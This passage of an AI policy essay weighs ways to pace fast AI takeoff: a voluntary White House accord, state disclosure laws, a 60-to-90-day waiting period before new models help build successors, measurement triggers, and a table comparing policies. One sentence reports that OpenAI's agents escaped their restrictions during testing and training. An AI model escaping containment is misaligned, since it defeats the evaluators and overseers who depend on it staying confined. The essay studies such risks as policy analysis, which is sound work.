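Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI soon promised to match it. The other steps need cooperation from competitors or governments. Amodei accepts that laws take time to pass and wants companies to agree on voluntary standards in the meantime, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

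On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The accord makes it easier for outsiders to learn about problems, but a company that found one could still decide to continue.

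State laws are binding but require little of AI developers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that California and New York require developers to publish a safety framework and report on their models' capabilities and risks. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has a law on audits, which can reveal whether a company keeps the commitments in its documents. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company worth a trillion dollars. These laws give officials some of the information they would need to decide on stronger measures, but none of them requires a company to stop if its research suddenly speeds up.

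### A speed limit on self-improvement

At the end of November, Amodei proposed a rule aimed at premise 1. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* recommends that legislation include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and a general slowing of the frontier. The speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build better ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version. The Straits Times reported that the company might lengthen the wait over time and had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January.

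A company can keep doing research with its previous model during a 60-day wait, so ten generations of AI could take less than 600 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest model of takeoff to estimate the effect of waits. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. If the trend between these two results continues, a 90-day wait would delay it by about six months, and a one-year delay would need a wait of about six months. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, so even the longest wait he recommends would provide at most half of his minimum.

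The waiting period's big advantage, apart from its effect on the final date, is that it applies to every new model, even if nobody has noticed that the model is dangerous. If a model could start a one-week foom, a 14-day wait would give evaluators time to examine it before anyone used it to develop its successor. This works only if the company can keep the model contained during the wait. OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions during testing and during training, both of which happen before a waiting period would end.

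Critics consider the proposal too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who says nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models one at a time, because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They fear that companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until federal rules are in place.

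Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will support them. According to Common Dreams, he said that the only bill the company's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft that would override some state laws. The draft would also let the government block a dangerous model only if it posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. In a fast takeoff, officials might have to act weeks before anyone could prove that a catastrophe was imminent, so this rule could prevent them from acting. Amodei now says that federal law should be a minimum and that most stricter state rules should stand.

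The evaluators may not see everything either. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting them in, but says neither has given them the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. He also worries that companies will learn to write risk reports that satisfy the law without revealing much.

### Would a trigger be in time?

A trigger has to be measurable. The obvious candidate is Anthropic's old threshold, two years of progress in one, because it measures the acceleration that premise 1 predicts. But in June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that measures of recursive self-improvement and loss of control did not yet exist. METR's November report on Anthropic was a serious attempt to measure recursive self-improvement. It raised the question, which Lorica (2026) asks in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, of what should count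 as AI-driven. A company might double its pace by hiring better researchers, or use AI for most of its research without going much faster.

Lawmakers would also have to decide how sure anyone must be that the pace has or has not doubled. METR's estimate of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, would not have triggered a rule that required a best estimate of at least 2, or one that required near-certainty that the pace had doubled. But a rule that applied unless the company could show with near-certainty that the pace had not doubled would already have been in force. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the same evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

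The other problem is delay. Anthropic said in November that it had crossed a threshold, which its models may already have passed by mid-July. A four-month delay is tolerable as long as AI progresses at only twice its old pace. But if the delay began with the third step of Rodriguez's sequence, those four months would bring more than three years' worth of progress at the old pace.

The reporting deadlines in state law would cause a similar problem. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury, and New York will give them 72 hours. California also requires summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models that companies use internally. A three-month takeoff could begin just after one summary and end before the next.

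Lawmakers can make these delays less dangerous by setting triggers low and deciding in advance what will follow. For example, a company whose research had sped up 1.5 times might have to stop using new models for research until independent evaluators agreed that it could continue. Some of these alarms would be false, and each would set the company back a few weeks or months. That setback is reasonable if a missed alarm could be fatal, and it is much smaller than the setback from a permanent ban. This policy would work best where evaluators were already inside the company and could order a pause without waiting for a new law.

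No such trigger would stop the takeoff that Byrnes expects. A small group with an obscure method would have no evaluators, no earlier rate of progress to compare with and perhaps no idea that it was close to superintelligence. Triggers are a good response to the kind of acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, and they would do more good if every leading company adopted them.

### How the policies compare

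The next table rates the main policies in three cases. In the first, one project goes through takeoff within months and leaves everyone else behind. In the second, takeoff is just as fast, but many projects go through it together. In the third, takeoff lasts years. The ratings are judgements based on the arguments so far, and they assume that the AI could be misaligned.

| Policy | Benefit if fast and local | Benefit if fast but widely shared | Benefit if slow | Cost | How easy to reverse |
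|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foom liability | Small, since courts are slow and a small group can't pay | Moderate, if insurers demand precautions beforehand | Large, since near misses are likely | Low or high, depending on M and F | Easy |
| Preparation, including ways to verify a halt | Moderate for a known company, small for a hidden group | Large, if officials already have the power to act | Large | Mostly public money | Easy |
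| Resilience | Small | Moderate, since defenders also have advanced AI | Large | Low | Easy |
| Early triggers with evaluators inside companies | Moderate for a known company, none for a hidden group | Moderate, if all the leading companies take part | Large | Low until a trigger is reached, then some delay | Easy, and too easy if voluntary |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Small to moderate, if the new model stays contained | Moderate, if everyone waits | Small | Slower progress | Easy |
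| Worldwide ban | Large if the AI needs a big cluster, small if it needs a few chips | Large if nearly all states comply | Moderate, since milder measures may be enough | Very high, including a risk of war | Hard |
| Single controller of advanced AI | Large or negative, depending on the controller | Moderate, through less racing | Small | Very high, including a risk of tyranny | Very hard, perhaps impossible |
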